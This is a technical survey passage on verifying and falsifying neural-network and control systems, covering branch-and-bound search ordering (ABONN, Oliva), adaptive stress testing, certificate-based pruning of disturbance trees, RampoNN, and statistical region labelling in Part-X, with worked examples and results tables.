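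Splitting improves the bounds fairly steadily, though a part can end up with a worse bound than the whole because alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues' verifier, chooses new slopes for its ReLU lines in each part. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of splits left the bound the same or better, depending on which of five image-classifying networks they tested. Their program extrapolates the trend to predict how many more splits a branch needs before the bound certifies it, then jumps to that depth without bounding the stages in between. This cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent over 500 problems, without changing which branches come first.

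### Starting from the worst point

A linear bound gives the worst point without extra computation. That point is always the corner of the cell where each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper end. Interval arithmetic may not give such a point, because its bound can depend on values that cannot occur together.

For systems that run over many steps, the analysis has to track which starting state leads to which final state. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, show how easily this information is lost. For example, the point 2 lies three quarters of the way along the range from −1 to 3. The function 2x² maps that range to [0, 18] and the point 2 to 8, but three quarters of the way along the new range is 13.5. A program that stores only the position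 along the range would therefore give the wrong state.

Zonotopes preserve the link between starting states and reachable states, unlike axis-aligned boxes. Polynomial zonotopes, a curved version that Kochdumper and colleagues use for nonlinear physics, also preserve it. Both express the reachable set as a formula in the starting state, so a program can search for the start that the formula maps furthest into the unsafe region and simulate from there.

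The real system may behave safely from the corner of the cell that is the worst starting point for the approximation. Its failures may start in the middle of the cell, where a local search from the corner might not find them. But testing the corner takes only one simulation, and if the run is safe, the result shows how much the bound exaggerated the danger at that point.

The search can also take its starting point from an unsound model. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes FReaK, a falsifier that learns a linear surrogate from simulations, computes the surrogate's reachable set, and solves for the trajectory with the lowest robustness score. If that trajectory is safe in the simulator, FReaK adds new simulation data, retrains the surrogate, and repeats the search.

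### How ABONN searches its tree

The program ABONN combines all three uses in a single search. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues built it to check image classifiers (*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, 2025). Given a network, an image and a limit on how far any pixel may change, ABONN checks whether any permitted change alters the label. It analyses the network alone, with no physics, closed loop or horizon.

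ABONN splits a problem by the sign of one ReLU's input. The branches of its tree are therefore cases inside one calculation, unlike the events in time that make up the trees in the next section. For each subproblem, a verifier returns a bound p, which is positive if it proves the subproblem safe, and otherwise a candidate counterexample. ABONN runs the network on the candidate to see whether it is real. It then gives the subproblem a score:

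- minus infinity if p is positive, because the subproblem is certified;
- plus infinity if p is negative and the candidate is a real counterexample;
- λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min in all other cases.

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p_min is the lowest bound, which keeps the last fraction between 0 and 1. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. Fukuda and colleagues include depth because approximation is less likely to explain why a subproblem still fails after many splits. But in their larger networks, K is between 4,852 and 6,756, so twenty splits add only about 0.002 to the score, and the bound determines which subproblem scores higher unless their bounds are very close.

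Each subproblem passes its score up the tree, and a parent takes the higher of its two children's scores. Starting from the top, ABONN walks down to a subproblem it has not yet split, choosing at each fork the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 ln N / n).

R is the child's current score, N is the number of subproblems at or below the parent in the tree, n is the same count for the child, and c is 0.2. This is the UCB1 rule, a standard formula from Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many game-playing programs. The second term grows for a child that the search has explored little, which protects against a misleading score.

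Fukuda and colleagues' small example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output O, where O + 2.5 must stay positive. The first bound is −2.7, but the candidate counterexample is not real, so ABONN splits the problem. The two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and their candidates are also false. With p_min at −2.7, the bound contributes 0.467 to the first half's score and 0.491 to the second's. The scores are otherwise equal, so ABONN splits the second half and finds a real counterexample in one of its parts, where the bound is −2. ABONN bounds five subproblems in total, while a breadth-first search, which finishes each level before going deeper, would have bounded seven.

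Suppose this last split had found no counterexample. The tree would then contain five subproblems, three in the favoured half and one in the other. The second term of the rule would be 0.21 for the favoured half and 0.36 for the other, so ABONN would switch halves unless the favoured half's score was at least 0.15 higher.

### What the ordering gained

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Two of the networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and three classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared ABONN with a breadth-first search that uses the same bounds, and with alpha-beta-CROWN. The table shows how many problems each program solved.

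| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Breadth-first | alpha-beta-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

On the digit networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than plain breadth-first search. On the photograph networks, it solved 248 of 336, compared with 76. The largest speedups over breadth-first search were 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, according to the paper's abstract. (Its discussion of the results puts the CIFAR-10 speedups at around 20 to 80 times, which does not fit that maximum.)

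If the gain comes from finding counterexamples sooner, it should appear on violated problems, which have a counterexample, and disappear on certified ones, where the program must settle every branch regardless of order. Fukuda and colleagues don't report separate speedups for the two kinds, but they plot the times for two networks. On the smaller digit network, ABONN did better than breadth-first search on violated problems and took almost the same time on certified ones. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was much faster on violated problems, many of which took breadth-first search the full 1,000 seconds allowed. Unexpectedly, it was also faster on certified problems. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that visiting subproblems in a different order led to better choices of which ReLU to split.

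That choice matters a good deal in itself. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test candidate splits two levels deep before choosing one near the top of the tree. In one version, they favour splits that settle the signs of similar numbers of other ReLUs on both sides. A split that settles five on each side scores 2.3, compared with 0.8 for one that settles nine on one side and one on the other. With lookahead, they solved up to 57 per cent more problems.

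These tests did not compare ABONN with a simulation search, so the speedups do not show that it finds failures faster than a falsifier would. In a closed loop, checking a candidate would take a full simulation to the horizon instead of one pass through a network, and the bounds used for the ranking would loosen with every step. The tree would probably divide boxes of starting states, since Akinwande and colleagues' program never selected a ReLU to split on its closed-loop benchmarks. A box can be halved indefinitely, so the depth term would need a scale other than K.

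### Greedy search, random detours and an earlier attack

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, July 2025), by an overlapping group, tests whether the search needs UCB1. It keeps ABONN's score and uses it in two versions of a program called Oliva. The greedy version always follows the higher score. The other uses simulated annealing, which makes more random choices early on and fewer as a "temperature" T falls. At each fork, it picks a child by coin toss with probability exp(−difference in scores / T), and otherwise picks the higher-scoring one. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent each round. With the scores from ABONN's example, which differ by 0.024, the lower-scoring child has a 49 per cent chance of being picked at the start and about a 1 per cent chance after 500 rounds.

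On 690 problems, the greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510 in a single run. Breadth-first search solved 276, alpha-beta-CROWN 307, and NeuralSAT, a verifier that tries a random attack first, 343. The largest speedups over breadth-first search were 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, but the median was only about 2.2, and in the worst case the greedy version took 50 times as long. On violated problems, the greedy version's median speedup was about 2.5 on one CIFAR-10 network and 3 on another. On certified problems, both versions took about as long as breadth-first search.

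Zhang, Bandara and colleagues argue that a greedy search can get trapped when the score is misleading, but the greedy search solved more problems overall than annealing did. It solved 40 that annealing missed, while annealing solved 11 that it missed. They also compared annealing with ABONN on 34 violated problems. On the harder ones, repeated annealing runs often found a counterexample where ABONN found none, and on one problem ABONN failed even when allowed to run past the time limit. This comparison favours annealing, however, because several runs use more computing time than one.

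BaB-Attack, a 2022 predecessor of both programs by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses branch and bound only to find counterexamples. It splits a problem several levels at once, bounds all the parts on a graphics processor, and randomly selects some to keep, favoring those with lower bounds. It never selects certified parts. It then splits the selected parts again, which takes it deep into the tree quickly. Unlike ABONN and Oliva, it abandons the parts it does not select, so it cannot certify a network even if it runs to the end. A second search starts from images that nearly fool the network and looks for real counterexamples close to them.

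In tests of BaB-Attack, ranking helped a lot on one network but little on another, where local search produced most of the gain. On the first, an MNIST network with 20 images known to have counterexamples, BaB-Attack found 8 when it chose parts at random and 16 when it used the bounds to rank them. Adding local search brought this to all 20. On the second network, with 616 images that neither standard attacks nor a verifier had settled, it found 4 with random choice, 6 with ranking, and 31 with ranking and local search.

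### Which should come first

The same study offers strong evidence for searching before proving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first ran standard gradient attacks on 10,000 images for each of six networks and found counterexamples for 13,430 images. A verifier then left 3,200 cases unsettled, and BaB-Attack found counterexamples in 88 of them. For problems like these, a tree search that began with the bounds would have spent most of its computation on failures that a simpler attack finds in seconds.

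Li and colleagues therefore put a quick attack first in their usual pipeline for control problems. If it finds nothing, the verifier makes one bounding pass over the whole domain. If that is inconclusive, branch and bound begins, starting from the bounds already computed, with further attacks on each part of the domain as it shrinks. They describe this order as a practical default and say that others may suit other problems.

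Searching first makes sense when simulations are fast and failures common, as with Cai and colleagues' braking car, because each failing run also saves a proof attempt that could not have succeeded. It is a poor use of time when failures are rare, as with König and colleagues' nearly perfect CartPole controller. Proving first is also better when a simulation takes minutes and a graphics processor can bound thousands of cells in the same time. But the proofs have to remove enough of the space to save more computation than they use, which depends on running times and success rates worked out in a later section.

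Alternating suits the cases between these extremes, since a smaller cell has tighter bounds and leaves less for a local search to cover. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) presents a verifier that alternates in every round. It encloses the network's possible outputs, tries to prove them safe, tests a candidate from the edge of the enclosure if the proof fails, and then shrinks and splits the input set. Alternating can spend too long on attacks in cells that are safe but have loose bounds. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) tests the inputs where the bound is worst and also runs longer gradient attacks, but it stops an attack early if success looks unlikely.

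All these programs can stop at the first counterexample because they only have to determine whether one exists. An engineer who wants a map of certified, falsified and unresolved cells has to continue after finding a failure, so ABONN and Oliva would save much less time on violated problems. It may even be better to reverse their search order and start with the cells whose bounds are just below zero. Each of these probably needs only a split or two before the analysis can certify it, so this order should certify more of the space before the budget runs out.

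## Pruning a tree of decisions and disturbances

A certificate for a starting cell covers only the later events it allows for. The same starting positions for two aircraft can lead to a safe pass or a collision, depending on when each pilot turns or climbs. The search therefore has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

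As a small example, a controller steers a car in a gusty crosswind. Let x be the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane, negative on the left. At each step the controller halves x, and then a gust w moves the car one metre left, one metre right or not at all, so x becomes x/2 + w. The run fails if the car is ever 1.7 metres or more from the centre. Three gusts to the right move a centred car to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75 metres. Of the 27 sequences of three gusts, only this one and its mirror image fail. A run of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion sequences.

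### Searching for the likeliest failure

In *adaptive stress testing*, a tree search or a learning agent picks the disturbances one step at a time and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming driver can swerve across the road at the last moment, and that an engineer learns little from such a case. They therefore maximise the product of the disturbances' probabilities, on condition that the run ends in failure.

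The search uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. At each step, the agent's reward is the log of the probability of the disturbance it picked. At the end of the run, the agent receives a fixed bonus if the run failed. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is the closest the run came to failure. Suppose gusts to the left and right each have probability 0.1, and a calm step has probability 0.8. The failing run scores 3 ln 0.1 = −6.9 plus the bonus. A calm run scores 3 ln 0.8 = −0.7 minus a miss distance of 1.7, for a total of about −2.4. The bonus therefore has to exceed about 4.5, or the agent will learn to choose calm weather.

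Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. The program chooses a path down the tree by a rule much like ABONN's, adds a new node, and finishes the run with random disturbances. Because disturbances can take any value in a range, a node could have infinitely many children, so the program limits them to 0.5 · N^0.85 after N visits, or about 25 after 100 visits.

The search was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system from the same family as ACAS Xu. The prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could neither read the state at a node nor restore it. Instead, the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Each node was a list of seeds, and the search returned to it by replaying the list from the start.

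Lee and colleagues took 100 starting positions for two aircraft, from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters, and ran 2,000 simulations from each. In 18 of the 100, they found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react, so the climb the system had ordered began from below the other aircraft. Plain random simulation, given the same computing time as the tree search, found no collisions. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues say that either no collision was possible or the search missed it.

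The seeds can also be used to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues fed the same seeds to ACAS Xa and its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded runs in which only one system failed. They searched 27,000 paths for each outcome and found 28 on which only ACAS Xa failed and 39 on which only TCAS did.

A learning agent can replace the tree. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) concludes that deep reinforcement learning finds likelier failures than tree search, and does so more efficiently. Corso and colleagues think such agents may suit long horizons because the agents learn a rule for choosing disturbances instead of storing whole sequences. They warn, however, that training can be wasteful and brittle. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to steer several ships into the path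 of a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. Their simulator joins black-box models from different suppliers and reveals only part of the state, so the agent keeps a memory of earlier observations. The agent stayed effective when they swapped in another version of the collision-avoidance system.

### A verifier inside each step

None of these searches includes a proof. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) added a network verifier in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, but they used it to find stronger disturbances rather than to cut branches.

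Julian and colleagues' controller uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. It shrinks each image to 128 grey pixels, which a small neural network turns into a rudder command. A disturbance can alter every pixel, so a tree search would have to choose 128 numbers at each step, which is impractical. In their method, the search chooses only the largest change δ allowed to any pixel and the direction in which to push the rudder. The verifier, Marabou, then finds the altered image within that limit that pushes the rudder furthest in the chosen direction.

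Marabou returns only a yes or no to queries such as whether any change within δ can move the command by at least ε. Julian and colleagues run ten of these queries at once, each with a different ε. They then repeat the process between the largest ε that returned "yes" and the smallest that returned "no" until the two are within 0.003 of each other.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with δ at 0.027. At 0.028 it found one that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.040 one that took 11. At 0.035 it found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, after pushing the rudder in one direction throughout had not been enough. The aircraft left the taxiway only when it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random image changes at each step, which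 took about as long, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centre, and a failure required 10.

Their results also qualify the finding about deep reinforcement learning. With two choices per step, tree search found the likelier failure (a log-likelihood of −148, against −197 for the learning agent). With six choices, the agent found the likelier failure (−167, against −250). But the agent took 24 to 36 hours, while tree search took 1 to 6 hours.

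The search found no failure at 0.027, but this doesn't prove that none exists. Each "no" from Marabou applies only to the image the simulator has just drawn. To prune a branch, the analysis would also have to bound the rudder commands for every image the aircraft might see later, which requires a model of how the view depends on the aircraft's position.

### When a branch may be cut

In the crosswind example, x halves at every step when there are no gusts, so an analysis that sets every w to zero certifies the whole starting cell from −0.5 to 0.5 metres for any horizon. This certificate prunes nothing, because it covers only one of the 27 sequences. Even the branch that begins with a calm step has to stay in the tree, since gusts may follow.

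A useful certificate accounts for the gusts. If the car starts less than 0.8 metres from the centre, the worst gust leaves it less than 0.8/2 + 1 = 1.4 metres away, and a second leaves it less than 1.4/2 + 1 = 1.7 metres away. Every such starting point is therefore safe for two steps, whatever the wind does.

Now let the car start at the centre with a horizon of three steps. The search cannot stop at the root, because the certificate covers only two steps. After a calm first step, the car is at 0 with two steps left, so the search can cut that branch and its nine sequences. A first gust to the right takes the car to 1 metre, which is outside the certified range. The next step takes it to −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 metres, with one step left. The search can cut the branches at −0.5 and 0.5, because a state that is safe for two steps is also safe for one. The same cuts apply after a first gust to the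 left, so the search removes 21 of the 27 sequences in total. The falsifier has to try the other six, and two of them fail.

In general, suppose an analysis has proved that no run starting in a set C fails within m steps under any disturbances from a set D. In a search with horizon H, a program may cut a node at time t if

- every state the node can stand for is in C,
- every disturbance the search could still apply is in D,
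- the number of steps left, H − t, is at most m, and
- no run has already failed on the way to the node.

A node often stands for more than one state. If the search starts from the whole cell between −0.5 and 0.5, a first gust to the right leads anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 metres. Only the states below 0.8 have a certificate, so the program must either keep the whole branch or split it. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) describes a tree with nodes of this kind. In its example, each branch fixes only whether the throttle and the brake are in the upper or lower half of their ranges, and a local search chooses the exact values. The method uses robustness scores and no proofs. A certificate for one of its nodes would have to hold for every state that the throttle and brake settings allowed by that node could produce.

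The condition on disturbances is just as strict. If gusts can reach 1.1 metres, a car at 0.5 metres can be at 1.35 after one step and at 1.775 after two, so the two-step certificate no longer holds.

"State" here must include everything that affects the future, such as a controller's memory. This is a problem for sealed simulators. In the aircraft tests by Lee and colleagues, a list of seeds leads to exactly one state, but the search cannot read that state, so it cannot check whether the state is in C. In the ship simulations, many internal states may fit what the agent has observed, and all of them would have to be in C.

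Sound cuts never remove the most likely failure, because the branches they remove contain no failures. They also shorten the random runs that complete each simulation, since a run can stop once it reaches a certified state with few enough steps left for the proof to cover. The program then has no miss distance for that run and needs a substitute, perhaps the safety margin from the proof.

The search can also prune branches by probability. Once it has found a failure with probability 0.001, it can drop any branch whose disturbances so far are less likely than that, because multiplying by further probabilities cannot increase the product. Such a branch may still contain failures, so dropping it does not prove it safe. The rule does not work with probability densities, because they can be greater than 1.

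### From Rampo to RampoNN

The branches of a tree can also be the controller's own decisions. Ordinary control code with k paths through its if-statements has k^H possible sequences of paths over H steps. For four paths and ten steps, that is 1,048,576 sequences.

*Rampo* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) searches this tree for sequences that can lead to a failure. A solver first computes the lowest and highest command that each path can produce. S-TaLiRo, a falsifier, then uses randomised optimisation to minimise the robustness score, looking for a failing run with commands within those ranges. If it finds none in part of the tree, Rampo removes that part.

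The ranges include every command the code can give, so a proof that no failing run exists within them would justify removing a branch. But a randomised search can miss a failing run, so the removed branches have not been proved safe. On simple models with up to ten state variables, Rampo found as many failing sequences as an exhaustive search over boxes of starting states, and was 3 to 98 times faster.

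RampoNN, which Tsujio and colleagues presented in November 2025, cuts branches using computed bounds instead. One of their two case studies is a water tank whose level h must not exceed 8 during 30 seconds of simulated time. The code has four paths. It fills the tank at full rate when h is at most 5, fills it at a rate of (7 − h)/2 between 5 and 7, drains it at (h − 7)/3 from 7 up to 10, and drains it at full rate at 10 or above. For the second path, the solver finds that the inflow is always between 0 and 1, and RampoNN then uses this range to represent the path.

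RampoNN next models the physics with a neural network, trained on simulations, that predicts the next state from the current state and the command. A second network computes the robustness score. It needs no training because Tsujio and colleagues build it directly from the requirement. For the tank, the score is the smallest value of 8 − h during the run. The other case study is a car engine, and its requirement is that at every moment the car's speed is below 100 miles per hour or the engine is turning at less than 4,300 revolutions per minute. Its score is the smallest value of max(100 − speed, 4300 − revolutions) during the run.

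To assess a branch, the analysis passes the whole range of possible states and commands through both networks and labels the branch SAFE, UNSAFE or UNCERTAIN according to the signs of the resulting bounds on the score. RampoNN cuts a SAFE branch and everything below it, stops splitting an UNSAFE one, and examines the k continuations of an UNCERTAIN one. It labels a continuation UNREACHABLE if none of the predicted states meets the condition for taking that path. For example, if a tank's level cannot rise above 6 in the next step, the system cannot take the path for levels of 10 and over. S-TaLiRo searches the sequences that are still uncertain at the full horizon.

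Both networks use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. The value of such a polynomial on its interval always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, which makes it easy to bound. But the score is no longer exact. The minimum of a and b equals (a + b − |a − b|)/2, so the program needs a polynomial that approximates |x|. On the interval from −1 to 1, the degree-two approximation has coefficients 1, 0 and 1 and equals (1 + x²)/2, which is 0.5 too high at x = 0. Higher degrees are more accurate, and RampoNN widens its bounds on the score to allow for the remaining error.

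### What RampoNN found

Tsujio and colleagues ran RampoNN and three baselines on both case studies, with horizons from 2 to 10 steps and a limit of three hours per run. S-TaLiRo, used on its own, ran out of time without finding any of the failures deep in the tree. Rampo covered the whole tree but found only a few failures. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks labelled almost every branch uncertain, pruned almost nothing and found no failures before the time limit. RampoNN found the most failures and was the only method to find the deep failures in the engine at ten steps.

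According to the abstract, RampoNN cuts the time needed to find failures by up to 98.27 per cent, which would make it about 58 times as fast. The abstract does not say which baseline or horizon this refers to. (Rampo's similar-looking figure of 98 was a factor and not a percentage.)

The ReLU version failed because its bounds were too loose. Tsujio and colleagues measured the looseness by comparing the box that each analysis computed for the plant model's output with the box around roughly ten million random samples. The table gives the excess volume for some of the networks they tested.

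| Plant model | Hidden layers | ReLU | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 3 of 128 units | 324% | 88% |
| Water tank | 4 of 1,024 | 21,927% | 150% |
| Engine | 3 of 256 | 293% | 135% |
| Engine | 4 of 1,024 | 15,396% | 404% |
| Engine | 5 of 2,048 | 1,870,008% | 1,901% |

The last Bernstein figure is 19.0082 per cent in the paper's text but 1,900.82 in its table. The volumes listed beside it show the table is right. The computed box has a volume of 11.19 million, and the other rows all imply a sampled box of about 559,000, a twentieth of that. The engine model has two outputs, so even the Bernstein box is about 4.5 times too wide in each direction if the excess is shared evenly.

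These results are weaker evidence against ReLUs in general than Tsujio and colleagues suggest. Their ReLU networks were also poorer models of the tank, with an average squared error of at least 0.61, compared with about 0.025 for the Bernstein networks. Other verifiers handle ReLUs by splitting a range of states when the bounds are too loose, but RampoNN's pseudocode has no such step.

Tsujio and colleagues' claim that their tree makes the work of the reachability analysis grow linearly with the horizon can only be true when pruning succeeds. Each uncertain branch has up to k continuations, so without pruning there can still be k^H sequences, as the ReLU version's time-outs illustrate.

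### How far to trust a SAFE label

Only the model of the physics is learned in these case studies, so RampoNN does not apply directly to a learned controller, which has no short list of paths. Even the 32 ReLUs in the taxiing network of Julian and colleagues allow up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) combinations of active and inactive units. A tree for such a controller would have to branch on ranges of commands or states instead.

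A learned plant model also weakens the proof. RampoNN enlarges the predicted states at every step to allow for the model's error, and if the allowance is large enough, a SAFE label holds for the real system too. But Tsujio and colleagues assume that someone has supplied an upper limit on this error. The test errors they report are averages, and the error can be large in a few states even when the average is small. Those states may be the ones that matter. For the engine, the allowance must also cover the effect of state variables that the network leaves out. The full model has more than ten state variables, but the network predicts only speed and revolutions, so two engines that match on both can still behave differently at the next step.

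The pseudocode also omits a necessary check of a branch's early steps. For a branch that begins with l steps of known paths, it bounds the score only over the remaining H − l steps. If the tank could overflow during the first l steps, a SAFE label for the rest would not justify cutting the branch.

Tsujio and colleagues call both tools "sound but not complete", meaning that the failures the tools report are real but the tools may miss others. The phrase describes counterexamples and doesn't make a SAFE label a proof about the real engine.

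In their last experiment, Tsujio and colleagues used RampoNN to debug the engine controller, starting with a version that had no if-statements. RampoNN found a failure in 40 seconds. They then added a safety mode for speeds above 80, and in about a minute RampoNN found another failure, with five steps of normal control followed by five in the new mode. The third version had four paths. After a 17-minute run, they concluded that it had no failures, though they describe all its branches as SAFE and in the next sentence mention a few that were still UNCERTAIN.

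That third version is line for line identical to the engine controller in the earlier comparison, where RampoNN found failures at ten steps. Tsujio and colleagues had also found a failing sequence in it with Rampo in 2024. All three results could be correct if the starting states, the speed limits or the engine models differed, but the 2025 paper mentions no difference between its own two experiments. Replaying one of the earlier failing runs under the conditions of the last experiment would show whether the controller was fixed.

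## Regions set aside on weaker evidence than proof

Rampo removes a branch from its tree when a randomised search finds no failing run there. Other methods exclude some starting states from the search on similar evidence, such as a batch of safe simulations, a statistical model or a graph built from recorded runs. Their results often look just like a map of certified, falsified and unresolved cells.

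One way to tell proof from weaker evidence is to ask what would have to be wrong for a failure to lie in a region that a method has set aside. A certified cell could contain a failure only if the proof tool had a bug or the analysed model differed from the real system. A region where 1,000 random simulations were safe could contain one even if nothing was wrong, because random starts can miss a rare failure.

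### A perfect classifier and one that is always wrong

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) studies an emergency brake that relies partly on a camera. An image classifier decides whether there is a car ahead. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, so a falsifier can't search the space of pictures directly. The paper begins instead by simulating two versions of the system that need no pictures, one with a perfect classifier and one with a classifier that is always wrong.

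Comparing the two versions sorts the starting states into three groups:

- If the car crashes even with a perfect classifier, the fault lies elsewhere in the system, and the start counts as a failure.
- If the car stays safe even with a classifier that is always wrong, the search skips the start.
- If the car is safe with the perfect classifier and crashes with the wrong one, the start belongs to the *region of uncertainty*. Only there do Dreossi and colleagues examine the real network.

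If an analysis computed both versions exactly, it could soundly skip the starts that are safe with an always-wrong classifier, provided that a real classifier, which is right about some pictures and wrong about others, never leads to a worse outcome. That seems reasonable for a brake, since each correct detection can only slow the car sooner, but it isn't true of every system. Suppose a sign at a fork points left. A car that always reads it correctly goes left, a car that always misreads it goes right, and both are safe. A car that changes its reading halfway may hit the barrier between the roads.

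A reachability analysis could remove the condition by treating the classifier's answer as a disturbance that can be right or wrong at each step. Any starting state it proved safe would then be safe with any classifier, including one trained later.

Dreossi and colleagues estimate the regions by simulating a sample of starts with their falsifier, Breach, rather than computing them exactly. If the samples are too far apart, the method can wrongly leave a start between two safe samples outside the region of uncertainty, even though the car would crash from it. They present the method as falsification and say that it could become verification if a verifier proved the two extreme versions safe and a systematic procedure covered the whole region of uncertainty.

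### The braking experiments

The car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances below 30 metres and the camera matters only beyond that, so the region of uncertainty lies entirely above 30 metres.

To find pictures that the classifier misclassifies, Dreossi and colleagues describe each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 points evenly over the resulting cube, generate a picture for each, and interpolate between the classifier's outputs. On 300 random test pictures, this approximation differed from the real classifier 8.7 per cent of the time for AlexNet and 17.3 per cent for Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

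They then ran simulations starting in the region of uncertainty, using pictures that the surrogate predicted AlexNet would miss. The robustness score is the smallest gap to the obstacle.

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Sideways position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5 | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5 | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0 | 12.41 |

Moving the other car to one side was enough to prevent the collision in both pairs. Three other candidates, including one at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, were also safe. Inception-v3 missed a car at 4.88 metres, but the brake does not use the camera at that distance, so the mistake had no effect.

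The collisions are genuine counterexamples in the simulator, because the simulation ran the real network. Dreossi and colleagues did not compare the method with a falsifier that searches all the starts, so how much time it saved is unknown.

### Part-X and its statistical boxes

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates what a search may have missed using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the robustness score at untested starts and gives each prediction a standard deviation. The standard deviation is zero at a simulated start and grows with distance from it, at a rate that depends on how quickly the score is assumed to change.

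Part-X fits a separate model in each box of starting states. With the settings for its main test, each round goes as follows:

1. Make sure that every undecided box has at least 30 simulated starts, then add 10 more, each where the model sees the best prospect of a new lowest score.
2. At many points in the box, compute the predicted score minus and plus 1.96 standard deviations.
3. Label the box "satisfying" if the lowest of these values is above zero, and "violating" if the highest is below zero.
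4. Halve the boxes that remain undecided, unless they have reached a minimum size.
5. Spread 100 more simulations over the labelled boxes, favouring those where the model thinks a negative score is likeliest. If the new results no longer support a label, the box becomes undecided again.

For example, a lowest prediction of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 3 − 1.96 = 1.04, so the box is satisfying. With a standard deviation of 2, the result is −0.92, and the box stays undecided.

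Because of the fifth step, Part-X runs fewer simulations in a box labeled satisfying but does not stop them. A wrong label may delay the discovery of a failure, but Part-X still has a chance to correct the label.

The theorems about Part-X bound the total volume of wrongly labelled space. They do not exclude a failing start inside a satisfying box, and Pedrielli and colleagues say that this error cannot be eliminated even in the long run. In the simplest version, the probability that the wrongly labelled volume stays within a chosen tolerance is at least the product of one factor, 1 − δ, for each newly labelled box, where

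δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n.

Here n is the number of simulations in the box, α is a significance level, and p is the probability the model assigns to a negative score. With p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, a box with 40 simulations has a δ of 0.40, and ten such boxes give a guarantee of only 0.6 per cent. With 500 simulations in each box, which would use the whole budget of 5,000, the guarantee rises to about 65 per cent. The full theorem multiplies in further factors of the same kind, so its guarantee is weak at budgets like these.

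It also rests on five assumptions. The starting set and the scores must be bounded, the score must be piecewise smooth, the first samples must give a model that passes cross-validation, and the model's parameters, including how quickly the score can change, must be known. The last is the hardest to accept, because Part-X estimates these parameters from its own simulations. If every failure lies in a narrow dip between the samples, the simulated scores look smooth, so Part-X underestimates the standard deviations and may label the box satisfying. DeepNNC's estimated slope has the same weakness. The formula for δ also comes from a result about randomly drawn samples, but Part-X picks many of its samples where it predicts low scores.

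### Failures that 250,000 simulations missed

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simplified F-16 fighter with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw vary, and its altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. For each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations per run and compared the results with those from the same number of uniformly random simulations. Each failing share in the table is their estimate of the failing volume divided by the volume of the full set of starting angles, about 0.0129 cubic radians.

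| Altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a failure | Random runs with a failure | Failing share, Part-X | Failing share, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 0.038% | 0.018% |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 0.032% | 0.006% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.026% | 0 |
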